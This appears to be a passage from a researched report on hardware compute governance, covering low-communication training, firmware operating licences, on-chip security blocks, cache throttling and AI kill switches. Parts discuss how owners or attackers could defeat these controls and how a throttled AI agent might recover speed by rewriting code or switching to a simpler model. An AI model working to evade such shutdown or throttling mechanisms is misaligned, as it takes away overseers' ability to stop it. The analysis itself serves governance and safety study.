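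*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) reported a larger run. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators could join or leave at will, from anywhere. Each participant trained for 30 steps between exchanges, then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, with each value rounded to two bits. It recorded what it had left out and added most of that to the next round. The data sent was more than 146 times smaller than a full set of 32-bit gradients, or about 2 GB per participant for a model of 72 billion parameters. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which presents the method, reported that sending the data over the internet added very little to the running time.

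Lidin and colleagues compared the result with two earlier models trained over the internet and two models of similar size trained in conventional data centres. The computing figures below use the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text.

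| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | Computing (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Consilience | internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 |
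| Llama 2 70B | data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B did slightly better than the data-centre models on MMLU and somewhat worse on HellaSwag. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of slow links, because the models were trained on different data and Llama 2 dates from 2023. It still shows that a developer can train a competent 72-billion-parameter model over such links, which the two earlier runs had left in doubt. But the run used only about a seventh of the computing that the same approximation gives for DeepSeek-V3, and about a twentieth of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

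Epoch AI found that training over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs, but did not expect it to catch up this decade. It saw gathering enough computing power from volunteers and small companies as a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. Designers of a fixed set can't rely much on that obstacle, because a company that bought 400 fixed pods would already own the chips and could keep them all in one building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes decentralised training, in which a community contributes its computers without a central coordinator, from distributed training across data centres. The company's training would be much closer to the second. A 1 GB/s boundary would also give each pod more than 100 times the bandwidth of the home connection in Epoch AI's example.

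### A limit 8,000 times lower

Scher and Thiergart calculated a limit that accounts for low-communication training. It was meant for a treaty between governments, under which inspectors could add special network equipment to chips already in use. A physical switch would set each pod's external connection to a normal high speed or a very low one. Inspectors and cameras would monitor the switch without access to the owner's code, data or models.

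Their aim was to make a large training run take about 100 times as long while letting text through. They started from Llama 3.1 405B, with pods of 128 H100s:

1. A full set of 16-bit gradients comes to about 812 GB. Meta's cluster completed a step every 6.2 seconds, so ordinary training needs about 131 GB/s in each direction.
2. Low-communication methods might make each exchange 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent. That reduces the requirement to 13.1 megabytes per second.
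3. To make training 100 times slower, the limit has to be about a hundredth of that. They proposed 1 megabit per second, or 125 kilobytes per second, in each direction.
4. A pod reading 40,000 tokens a second, at 17 bits per token, needs 85 kilobytes per second, which still fits.

Their limit is 8,000 times lower than 1 GB/s. In the example with 70 billion parameters, 500 steps of calculation take 83 minutes, but exchanging the full gradients afterwards would take about 13 days. Even with Covenant's compression, sending 2 GB would take more than four hours, while 30 steps of calculation take five minutes. The lowest bandwidth that *Decoupled DiLoCo* gives for its much smaller model is 50 times higher than this limit, and it keeps the chips busy half the time.

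Better training methods could shrink this margin. If a developer could combine Covenant's compression with 500 steps between exchanges, the upload would take only about three times as long as the calculations. Nobody has shown that this combination works for a model of that size, but Scher and Thiergart expect that regulators would have to revise the limit as methods improve. They also call their figures illustrative. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what threshold would stop the largest training runs without restricting legitimate scientific computing.

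A limit this strict also interferes with ordinary work. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow a burst of high-speed transfer about every 48 hours. A one-megabyte image would occupy the whole connection for eight seconds, and they accept that many pods might be limited to producing text. Because a hidden radio link could easily exceed the limit, they also suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

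### Smaller pods and limited memory

A regulator could also make the pods smaller. On Epoch AI's trend, training on 100,000 accelerators would need about six times as much computing in pods of eight as in a single cluster, and three times as much in pods of 256. Small pods also run short of memory, because in DiLoCo each pod has to hold the whole model. Ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter for the model, its gradients and the records used to update it. At that rate, a pod of eight H100s, with 80 GB each, could hold about 40 billion parameters and a pod of 128 about 640 billion, so a model like Llama 3.1 405B would fit only in the larger pod.

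But eight H100s don't have enough memory even to run Llama 3.1 405B at 16-bit precision. Companies that serve large models want big groups of fast-linked chips, so shrinking the pods would hurt them too. Memory per chip is also rising, and each participant in Covenant could help train a 72-billion-parameter model with eight B200s.

A developer whose model doesn't fit in one pod's memory could divide its layers among several pods, which would pass along intermediate results for each token. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, each token requires sending 5,000 16-bit numbers, so their bandwidth limit allows 12.5 tokens a second. Compressing the data 100-fold would raise that to 1,250, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama. At 1 GB/s, however, the same compression would allow 10 million tokens a second, more than Meta achieved. Pluralis has compressed such data up to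 100-fold, though for a model of only 8 billion parameters. Limiting pod memory is therefore a serious barrier only if the connection between pods is also very slow.

### Training that resembles ordinary use

A boundary that lets text through also allows the parts of training that consist of generating text to be split across it. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, and training then adjusts its parameters based on their scores, which takes less computing. For INTELLECT-2, a later Prime Intellect model, generating attempts used four times as much computing as training on them. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a very large future project to go into generating such attempts and synthetic training data, both of which are easier to spread across sites than initial training.

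Pods would still have to receive updated copies of the model, and a very low limit would delay those updates. Generating synthetic data doesn't require updates while the model producing it stays the same. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that if generating data came to account for most of the resources used in training, limits on links might slow training very little.

### Adding licences

O'Gara and colleagues expect low-communication training to do the most damage to cluster limits and workload verification, and less to licensing. An operating licence can count the work done on each chip, however often the chip exchanges data.

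Some proposals combine restrictions on connections between chips with remote approval or licensing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, suggested in its February 2024 reply to the BIS request that hardware could require remote approval when it belonged to a cluster above a certain size or link speed (Chaudhry and Klein 2024, *FLI Response to BIS*). An authority would then allocate the computing time needed for large training runs. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* likewise lists fixed sets of chips and bandwidth limits alongside licences that work offline, and proposes phasing in the requirements because some mechanisms may need years of research.

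The institute's version still requires a chip to detect that it is part of a large cluster. This is hard when the chip can detect only its neighbours, and harder if the cluster consists of pods that rarely communicate. Requiring a licence for every chip avoids that problem, but a university with 64 accelerators would then need licences too.

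## Operating licences delivered through firmware

An operating licence covers one accelerator, so the limit on a chip doesn't depend on the size of its cluster. A chip without a current licence stops working or runs very slowly. CNAS and RAND both outlined the idea in January 2024. Its proponents call it offline licensing because the licence is a small file that can reach a chip without a network connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives a step-by-step procedure for the simplest version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips with a firmware update.

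### The licence and the procedure

Each licence contains one chip's ID number, the licence's own number, and an allowance in clock cycles, the regular pulses that pace a processor's work. The licensing authority signs all three with its private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, and the manufacturer's signature on the firmware protects that key from alteration.

After secure boot, the chip goes through these steps:

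1. It looks in its memory for a licence that passes four checks. The identity number must match the chip's own. The licence number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used. The allowance must be reasonable, for example not negative. The signature must match both the contents and the authority's public key.
2. If no licence passes, the chip displays an error message and does no calculations until it receives one that does.
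3. If a licence passes, the chip records its number as used and then adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down while the owner uses the chip normally.
5. At zero, the chip halts and returns to the first step.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.8 GHz, or 1.8 billion cycles per second, would use that up in about 6.4 days. At 1.2 GHz, the licence would last about 9.6 days. If a developer trained a model on 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 1.8 GHz, each chip would need five licences, for a total of 50,000.

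A single chip with an expired licence could hold up a whole training run, so Petrie would like each chip to store several licences and move from one to the next without a break.

### What the meter counts

Kulp and colleagues at RAND divided any such scheme into three parts: a licence, a meter and a throttling action, which is whatever the chip does when the allowance runs out. O'Gara and colleagues reproduce their list of quantities that a chip could meter, along with the kind of work each one indicates:

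| Quantity | Work it indicates |
|---|---|
| Uses of the floating-point circuits | high-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Uses of the integer circuits | high-speed matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | handling of model weights, intermediate results and training data |
| Data sent over the interconnect | training or inference spread over many chips |
| Data exchanged with the host server | saving copies of a model, loading data, distributed training |
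| Energy used | how heavily the owner uses the chip |
| Clock cycles | how heavily the owner uses the chip |

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they closely track running time, which is easy to write into a regulation. Many chips also have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering.

Clock cycles are a cruder measure of training than operations are. The sample licence would let an H100 perform at most 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but cycles also pass while the chip waits for data. In the earlier example of pods that exchange gradients across a 1 GB/s boundary after every step, waiting would use up about 97% of each licence. A meter on the interconnect would instead undercount training, because a developer using low-communication training could do a lot of work while sending little data.

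Using several meters at once would make tampering harder and let regulators adapt if developers changed their methods. Petrie adds that the owner has to lose something when the readings don't match, such as the rest of the current allowance. An honest owner with a faulty meter would face the same penalty.

### Halting or slowing down

Petrie's chip halts completely when its allowance runs out. The RAND version is milder. Ansari reports that a chip with an expired licence would fall back to 1% of its computing performance. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would perform like 100, and a 30-day training run would take more than eight years. An owner whose renewal arrived late could still run small tests or save some work.

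A designer could also throttle only one function, such as memory transfers. O'Gara and colleagues point out that secure boot is already an extreme form of throttling, since a chip with unauthorised firmware does not start. They also say that researchers still need to study how owners might get around throttling on current chips.

### Why the authority withholds permission

A government could not rely on sending a smuggled accelerator a command to stop, because the owner could block the command by keeping the chip off the network, and the government might not know where the chip was. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives this as the reason for using a "deadman's switch", which stops a machine unless someone keeps authorising it to run. If the owner blocks messages to a licensed chip, the chip receives no new licences and stops when its current one expires.

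Stolen chips would stop working once their licences ran out. A smuggler would have to keep submitting false applications for as long as the chips were in use. An inspector who found chips missing from a data centre could stop those chips' licences from being renewed.

Refusing to issue more licences stops a chip slowly, because the chip can keep running until it has used up the licences its owner already holds. One unused sample licence allows up to 6.4 more days of continuous running, and ten allow up to 64. The authority can shorten the delay by issuing smaller allowances, but then approved owners have less time to fix renewal problems.

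A chip that receives no licence stops working whatever the reason, so a broken connection or a failure at the authority's office has the same effect as a refusal. In the 2025 paper, Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore contact, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. If the authority permanently lost its private key, every chip that relied on it would eventually stop for good, so Petrie also recommends keeping copies of the key in several places.

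### Reused licences and the supply of fuses

To reject used licences, a chip needs a reliable record of those it has accepted. Ordinary flash memory is a poor place for that record because people can usually change its contents from outside the chip. Petrie prefers electronic fuses, components that a chip can burn once and never restore. Chips commonly use them to store the minimum firmware version for rollback protection. If the chip burns one fuse for each licence it accepts, the count of used licences can only go up.

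A firmware update cannot add fuses, however, and Petrie thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. The number available on the H100 is not public. The fewer there are, the longer each licence has to last, as these figures for a chip running continuously for five years at 1.8 GHz show:

| Spare fuses | Duration of each licence | Allowance (clock cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 61 days | 9.5 × 10¹⁵ |
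| 100 | 18 days | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 284 | 6.4 days | 10¹⁵ |
| 1,826 | 1 day | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |

With 100 fuses, the authority would need 18 days to stop a chip that had just started a new licence. According to Petrie's 2025 paper, daily licences would need about 2,000 fuses, which a manufacturer could include in a new chip.

Restarts make the shortage worse because, under the 2024 design, the chip loses its meter count when the power goes off, and the owner loses whatever was left of the licence. To save the count, the chip would need memory that it could rewrite but its owner could not, which brings back the problem the fuses were meant to solve.

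If an operator switches a chip off once a week for maintenance, an 18-day licence lasts at most seven days, and 100 fuses run out after 700 days, less than two years into the chip's five-year life. Larger allowances would not help, because every restart burns a fuse no matter how much of the licence is left. Once the fuses ran out, the chip would have to either stop permanently or run without protection against reused licences.

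For chips without suitable memory, Petrie suggests a method that needs no permanent record. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a random number, which the owner sends to the authority. The chip accepts only a licence issued for that request, so old licences no longer work. However, the owner must contact the authority after every restart. Petrie's 2025 design, which moves the licence checks from firmware into circuits spread across the chip, uses the same method.

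### Copied licences

Petrie's design ties each licence to an identity number stored in the chip, so one licence can't run thousands of chips as long as nobody can change that number. The owner can read the number and needs it to apply for a licence. A data centre with 10,000 accelerators would need 10,000 separate licences at each renewal, though software could handle most of the work. O'Gara and colleagues list checking licences across hundreds of thousands of chips as an open research question.

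### Stockpiling brings reporting back

The basic procedure doesn't prevent an owner from saving licences for later. If the authority issued one sample licence every 6.4 days for a chip that ran only half the time, the owner would have about 28 left over after a year. If the authority then stopped issuing licences, the chip could run continuously for another six months.

Petrie's remedy is attestation: before issuing more licences, the authority could require a statement, signed by the chip, that it had used the earlier ones. But this statement is a usage report, because the authority can work out from it the longest time the chip could have run. If a chip proves that it has used 40 sample licences, it has run for at most 257 days at 1.8 GHz. The true figure may be lower because restarts waste part of the allowance. The authority doesn't learn what the chip calculated, but running time is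 one of the figures that developers use to estimate training compute for the EU.

The authority has other options, each with a drawback. It could put an expiry date on every licence, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner could not set back. It could require the start-up requests described above, which make stockpiling harder because nobody can sign a licence before the chip has generated its request. It could also issue only a few licences at a time and accept that owners would save some of them. Petrie leaves the number to the authority, which must weigh owners' convenience against the ability to stop chips quickly in an emergency.

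Applying for a licence can also reintroduce reporting. In the simplest version, an owner would email the authority a list of chip identity numbers. Petrie suggests that the authority could also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. The chips would send nothing, but the owner would make declarations much like those required by a reporting law, and the authority would need inspections to check them.

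Petrie thinks a regulator should decide which licences to approve, because chip makers have conflicting interests, such as avoiding the bad publicity of refusing a customer. A chip maker could still distribute the approved licences from its own servers.

### Intel On Demand

The closest commercial precedent is Intel On Demand. Intel built special-purpose circuits into its Xeon server processors, for jobs such as moving data and balancing workloads, but left some of them switched off until the customer paid to unlock them after sale. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite the system as a model for licensing AI chips, and Ansari notes that RAND made the same comparison.

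In *Documentation*, part of a proposed change to the Linux operating system, Box (2021) described how a customer would activate a processor feature. The customer first stores a certificate containing a key in the processor's permanent memory, then loads an activation file for the feature. According to the Linux kernel's documentation, the hardware uses the key to check the file and then changes the processor's configuration. The feature becomes fully available after the customer switches the machine off and on again.

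Intel's customers could pay once for permanent use of a feature or pay according to how much they used it. For pay-per-use customers, the processor kept usage figures that software could read as a "meter certificate", according to a note in the Linux kernel's source code. The pay-per-use version therefore combined a lock on the chip with usage reporting.

Intel On Demand shows that a manufacturer can sell processors that check licences and switch on circuits years after leaving the factory. It is weaker evidence that such locks would withstand a determined owner. A customer who didn't pay still had a working processor and lacked only some optional features. An AI developer that was denied an operating licence could lose the use of an entire cluster, so it would have far more reason to attack the lock.

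Intel now appears to have abandoned the system. It archived the project's public code in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. Customers had objected to paying extra for circuits already inside processors they had bought. Intel offered the system on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons but not on the newer Xeon 6, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*.

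Software vendors still routinely deliver licences offline. For example, a customer whose data centre has no connection to Nvidia's licensing portal can download licences elsewhere and upload them by hand to an on-site server. These licences control Nvidia's software but do not lock the accelerator.

### A one-year plan, two years later

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. The manufacturer could begin deployment within a year of starting work, including on chips already sold. A version with stronger hardware protection would take two to four years, but it could use the same licences, so governments could set up the approval process in the meantime. CNAS likewise suggested starting with firmware, on chips exported to places with a high risk of diversion.

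Petrie's estimate assumed that existing chips had the necessary security features. Nvidia says one H100 model has secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie inferred that the chip also has some secure permanent memory, since rollback protection needs it, but could not tell how much was free.

As with Nvidia's mining limiter, people who already owned the chips would have little reason to install the update. Petrie suggested that governments could make the update compulsory, or that owners who refused it could lose their warranty or their easier access to future chips. The update would also have to raise the minimum firmware version, and attestation could confirm that this had happened on a given chip.

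The plan has made little visible progress. In September 2025 Al Ramiah and colleagues still repeated Petrie's estimate of "within a year", and in April 2026 Ansari classed hardware-enforced licensing as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Al Ramiah and colleagues also rated the firmware version's resistance to tampering as low. Petrie warned in the 2025 paper that sophisticated physical attacks could defeat firmware-based licensing because it has single points of failure.

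Secure boot would prevent a government from installing the licensing code without the manufacturer's signature, and Nvidia opposes such controls. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its accelerators "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". US lawmakers have not tried to overrule the company on this in the Chip Security Act, a bill on safeguards for exported chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's operation.

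Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) described the operating licence as a possible way to cut off a dangerous AI system's computing power, but still as a proposal that needed hardening. Petrie's firmware version would be very slow for this purpose. Axios reports that OpenAI's staff must pause an agent's suspicious activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. To match that speed, an authority would have to renew each chip's licence 48 times a day, and a chip with 100 spare fuses would run out in about two days.

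## Off-switches and throttles built into the silicon

Firmware checks an operating licence in one place, so one successful attack there can unlock the whole accelerator. Petrie's 2025 design moves the check into thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block controls an essential operation and needs its own fresh authorisation from the licensing authority. Manufacturers would have to design the blocks into new chips, since a firmware update could not add them to chips already sold.

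### How a block renews its licence

A block can do something very simple, such as adding numbers or routing each data packet left or right based on the first bit of the packet's address. If the block stops, any calculation that passes through it goes wrong.

Each block goes through the same cycle:

1. When the power comes on, the block sets its allowance to zero and withholds its operation.
2. It generates a 128-bit random number. A controller on the chip collects the numbers from all the blocks, and the owner passes them to the authority.
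3. If the authority approves, it signs one licence for each number and sends the licences back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuit, and checks that the licence is for the number it has just generated. If so, it raises its allowance by a set amount.
5. Each time the block performs its operation, the allowance falls by one. At zero, the block stops.

The controller and the owner's network need little protection because an altered number or licence would fail the check. Using fresh random numbers also avoids the shortage of fuses in the firmware version.

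An old licence would work again only if a block repeated an earlier number. Petrie estimates the risk for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, two licences per block per day and five years of use. Those inputs give 3.65 × 10¹² past licences. The paper gives a figure ten times higher, but the error does not affect its conclusion. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible numbers, so the chance that a new number matches one from an old licence is roughly 1 in 10²⁶.

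The same inputs imply signing two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* that each data-centre chip could require a keep-alive message every minute. At that rate, a million chips with Petrie's blocks would need nearly 17 million signatures a second, and a network failure lasting a few minutes could stop them all.

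### The cost in transistors and outgoing data

Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block.

| Blocks per chip | Transistors | Share of an H100's 80 billion | Random numbers sent per renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 0.00005% | 16 bytes |
| 1,000 | 40 million | 0.05% | 16 kB |
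| 10,000 | 400 million | 0.5% | 160 kB |

Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add protection against tampering and against leaks through the chip's power use. Smartcards and payment terminals have needed extra area, power and design effort for such protection. But even if the protection tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would take up only 1.5% of an H100. Leaks are also mainly a danger for variants of the block that store a secret, because the main design contains only a public key.

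These blocks must send out new random numbers at every renewal, which may be harder to accept. In the basic firmware version, licences only travel inwards. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kB, which fits a chip with somewhat fewer than 1,000 blocks, and acknowledges that it could raise concerns about leaks, especially in data centres that are not connected to outside networks. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so a guard inspecting the outgoing file could not tell whether it also contained something secret.

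With 1,000 blocks per chip and two renewals a day, 10,000 chips would send out 320 MB daily. A single renewal could hold a password, but leaking a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, stored at one byte per parameter, would take almost six years at that rate. With 10,000 blocks per chip, it would take seven months.

In the main design, these numbers don't identify individual chips, so the authority can see how many blocks an owner is renewing but not where the chips are or what they are calculating. It would need a separate check to find out which chips it was licensing.

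### Why redundancy changes the odds

Petrie's design is meant to reverse the usual advantage of attackers, who need to succeed only once while defenders must stop every attack. Someone who holds the chip would have to defeat its blocks one after another without damaging the logic beside them.

If an attacker can defeat any one block 99.9% of the time and has to defeat all 1,000 blocks on a chip, they unlock 37% of chips. With 10,000 blocks, they unlock about one chip in 22,000. The attacker also has to repeat the work on each new chip, which matters because Petrie's goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Petrie's main adversary is a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion.

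These odds hold only if a single working block is enough to ruin the chip's results. Petrie assumes this in one passage, but in another describes an attacker disabling only a majority of the blocks. If the chip could work around a few dead blocks, an attacker with a 99.9% success rate would almost always win. Designers would therefore have to make sure that every useful route through the chip passes through at least one block, and Petrie wants several on each.

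Redundancy also helps much less if all the blocks share a flaw, because the same attack would work on every block. Petrie suggests mixing several independently designed types, including some that would withstand a quantum computer. One type uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each licence must reveal 50 of them, chosen by the block's random number. About 100 licences, enough for five years of monthly renewals and some restarts, would reveal up to half the secret. An attacker would then need around 2²⁵ guesses to forge a licence, which would take about a year at one guess per second. Frequent restarts would use up the secret sooner.

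Ansari divides likely attackers into companies avoiding rules, well-funded groups outside government, and states. For the first two, the protection only has to make evasion cost more than compliance. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be implausibly expensive. Ansari therefore worries more about a state inserting a weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect an entire production run. Petrie proposes taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips to detect such a weakness.

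Each of the thousands of checks is also another way for an honest owner's chip to fail. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of a permanent fault, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would stop working. Petrie expects ordinary chip-testing methods to control this risk, as they do for other circuits that designers reuse.

### What remains unbuilt

No working accelerator with these blocks exists. Leading chip designers would have to agree to include them, fit them into an already crowded layout and let outsiders examine the design and manufacture closely enough to trust the result. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out protections for AI systems facing the most capable attackers, warns that hardware security features take years to develop. Customers have to approach suppliers while the chip's architecture is still being planned.

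The CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years covers only development. Ansari notes that CNAS allows another four years before enough of the chips in use have the new hardware. If a manufacturer began development at the end of 2026, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

### Slowing the chip's memory

Ma and Forzani (2026), with two colleagues at Princeton University, propose a milder intervention in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, mainly for cases where an AI agent has permission to run but begins to do harm. The accelerator would work at full speed until it received a trigger, then slow down by a chosen amount.

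The researchers' method limits how quickly data reaches the circuits that do the arithmetic. Each group of these circuits has a small, fast shared memory. The whole chip shares a larger L2 cache, which holds recently used data so that the chip doesn't have to fetch it from slower main memory. The researchers chose four limits: shrinking the usable part of the cache, delaying requests to it, reducing the number of replies it sends, and allowing fewer simultaneous accesses to shared memory.

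A language model reads many tokens of a prompt at once, so the chip can reuse the data it fetches from memory for a lot of arithmetic, but it writes an answer one token at a time, with much less arithmetic for each number fetched. The table gives the simulated loss of speed when the researchers cut each resource to an eighth, or multiplied delay by eight. It also lists the amount of hardware needed, counted in flip-flops, which are circuits that each store one bit.

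| Limit | Speed lost when reading | Speed lost when writing | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Longer delay at the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Fewer replies from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Fewer accesses to shared memory | 63% | 17% | 0 |

An 80% loss means that the same work takes five times as long. But shrinking the cache hardly affects how fast a chatbot writes its answer, and delaying the cache hardly affects how fast it reads the prompt, so a chip would need more than one limit to slow both. A second limit usually adds little once the first is holding up the work, but a few pairs reinforce each other. For example, shrinking the cache forces the chip to use its main memory more, so slowing the main memory then has a larger effect.

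The four limits would need little hardware. At roughly 25 transistors per flip-flop, storage for all four would take about 650,000 transistors, equivalent to 16 of Petrie's blocks. This estimate excludes some control logic and the circuit that checks the trigger.

### Separating AI from other programs

Nvidia's mining limiter had to detect a particular program, whereas Ma and Forzani's chip would apply its limits to everything it ran. Their design relies on language models being affected most, because they make heavy use of the restricted resources. Ma set out the idea earlier in *ai safety blog*, which argues that AI depends unusually heavily on memory bandwidth, while scientific computing depends more on the number of arithmetic units.

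The Princeton group tried the limits on six of Nvidia's sample programs, which covered scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. All but one slowed far less than the language-model calculations. The exception was FDTD3d, a physical simulation program that also depends on shared memory and slowed when the researchers restricted it. When they switched off some of the chip's processing cores instead, nearly every program slowed along with the AI calculations. They also rejected lower clock speeds as too indiscriminate, although slowing the clock of the chip's internal network cut reading speed by 87%.

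Six sample programs at their default settings are weak evidence that ordinary users would avoid the slowdown. The AI calculations in the test were mostly large matrix multiplications, and a scientific program that relies on the same kind of multiplication would probably slow down just as much. Ma's blog also lists ray tracing, a graphics technique, as dependent on cache size, so shrinking the cache might slow it too.

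### Results from a simulator

Ma and Forzani measured all the slowdowns in AccelSim, using it to simulate a graphics processor resembling an A100 cycle by cycle. They ran matrix multiplications and other calculations with the dimensions used in DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. They then added up the results for the main calculations to estimate the effect on a whole model, and found much the same pattern.

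The tests did not cover training. Training also involves large matrix multiplications, so the limits that slow reading would probably affect it too, but it is unknown by how much. This is a significant gap for anyone hoping to enforce a training threshold.

On the simulated chip, restricting shared memory took full effect within about 5,000 clock cycles, or 3.5 microseconds on an A100. Shrinking the cache took around 80,000 cycles, or about 57 microseconds, because data already stored there remained usable until new data replaced it. The paper gives the second time as 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake.

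Ma and Forzani argue that an AI could not recover much speed by rewriting its software, because the programs they tested already adapt well to the hardware. DeepSeek's success with the H800's slower links is a reason for caution about this argument, because its engineers changed the model as well as the code. A smaller or differently designed model might lose less speed on a throttled chip. Ma and Forzani would still count the throttle as successful if the AI switched to a simpler model, because the switch would make it less capable.

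### Who or what triggers the slowdown

The Princeton design leaves detection to other systems. A circuit on the chip might one day recognise dangerous behaviour, which would keep the whole process local, but this requires a much better understanding of what happens inside AI models. Alternatively, a trusted authority could send the chip a signed message. The chip would not need to report anything, but the authority would have to learn of the danger from someone, probably an operator monitoring the AI, so enforcement would still depend on usage reporting.

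Co-author Joseph Forzani had already designed a trigger of this kind in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026). The circuit recognises a 64-byte message, checks it with a secret key stored on the chip and rejects repeats. The check takes about 1,376 cycles, or a microsecond at an A100's speed, and the circuit occupies less than a millionth of the chip. Forzani also tried disguising the message as ordinary sentences, but statistical analysis could detect them.

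Unlike Petrie's blocks, the throttle does nothing if the owner keeps the message from arriving. Ma and Forzani also assume that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, while Petrie expects attackers to try. The throttle is therefore better suited to a data centre whose owner wants help controlling an AI than to one whose owner is evading a rule. A manufacturer could combine the designs by making a chip slow down when its licence expires, much as in RAND's version.

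### Slowing down or switching off

Slowing a chip is most useful when nobody is sure that anything is wrong. After a false alarm, a slowed chip would only have run the owner's programs less quickly, whereas a halt would have stopped every program on the chip, not just the suspect one. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, advises policymakers to look for the least disruptive action that will end an incident.

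Slowing a chip may only delay a dangerous computation. If an AI agent needed ten hours of computing to complete an attack, cutting the chip to a fifth of its speed would stretch this to 50 hours. The extra 40 hours help only if someone uses them to investigate and intervene. A developer determined to finish a forbidden training run could wait, or use five times as many chips. A full stop is much more effective against such a developer, provided the off-switch works.

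Many emergencies would need neither design. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that a local kill switch is technically trivial because someone can unplug a cable. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), developers would do this themselves by disabling or slowing technical processes, so the bill does not depend on new chips. Controls in the silicon matter more when the owner refuses to act or when nobody knows where the chip is.

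### Ansari's feasibility ratings

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms, seven of them for enforcement, on a four-step scale. The scale is based on technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (a basic concept) to 9 (a proven system). "Currently deployable" means levels 7 to 9. "Near-term" means levels 4 to 6, where a mechanism needs more engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means levels 2 and 3, which cover plausible ideas without working prototypes, and "speculative" means level 1. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

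| Enforcement mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies refusing or limiting access | currently deployable |
| Export controls on chips | currently deployable |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and production | currently deployable for equipment; near-term for wider production controls |
| Licensing of large training runs | currently deployable through reporting; requires R&D if hardware enforces it |
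| Limits on links between chips | near-term with outside equipment; speculative inside the chip |
| Off-switches inside the chip | requires R&D |
| Slowing or disabling chips remotely | requires R&D technically; speculative politically, because of objections over sovereignty |

The mechanisms that Ansari considers deployable all rely on companies, officials or customs controls. Ansari rates those that would make the chip itself enforce a rule as "requires R&D" at best.

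Engineers have made some progress since then. Forzani wrote and verified the trigger for two small graphics processors in RTL, the code from which engineers produce a chip's circuits. Malek did the same kind of design work for the shared-memory limit in *The AI Kill Switch* (2026), and Petrie and Peter Drotos have posted an architecture for the security blocks online. This work still belongs under "requires R&D" on Ansari's scale because nobody has yet put any of it into a working AI accelerator.

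## A programmable processor that checks rules beside the chip

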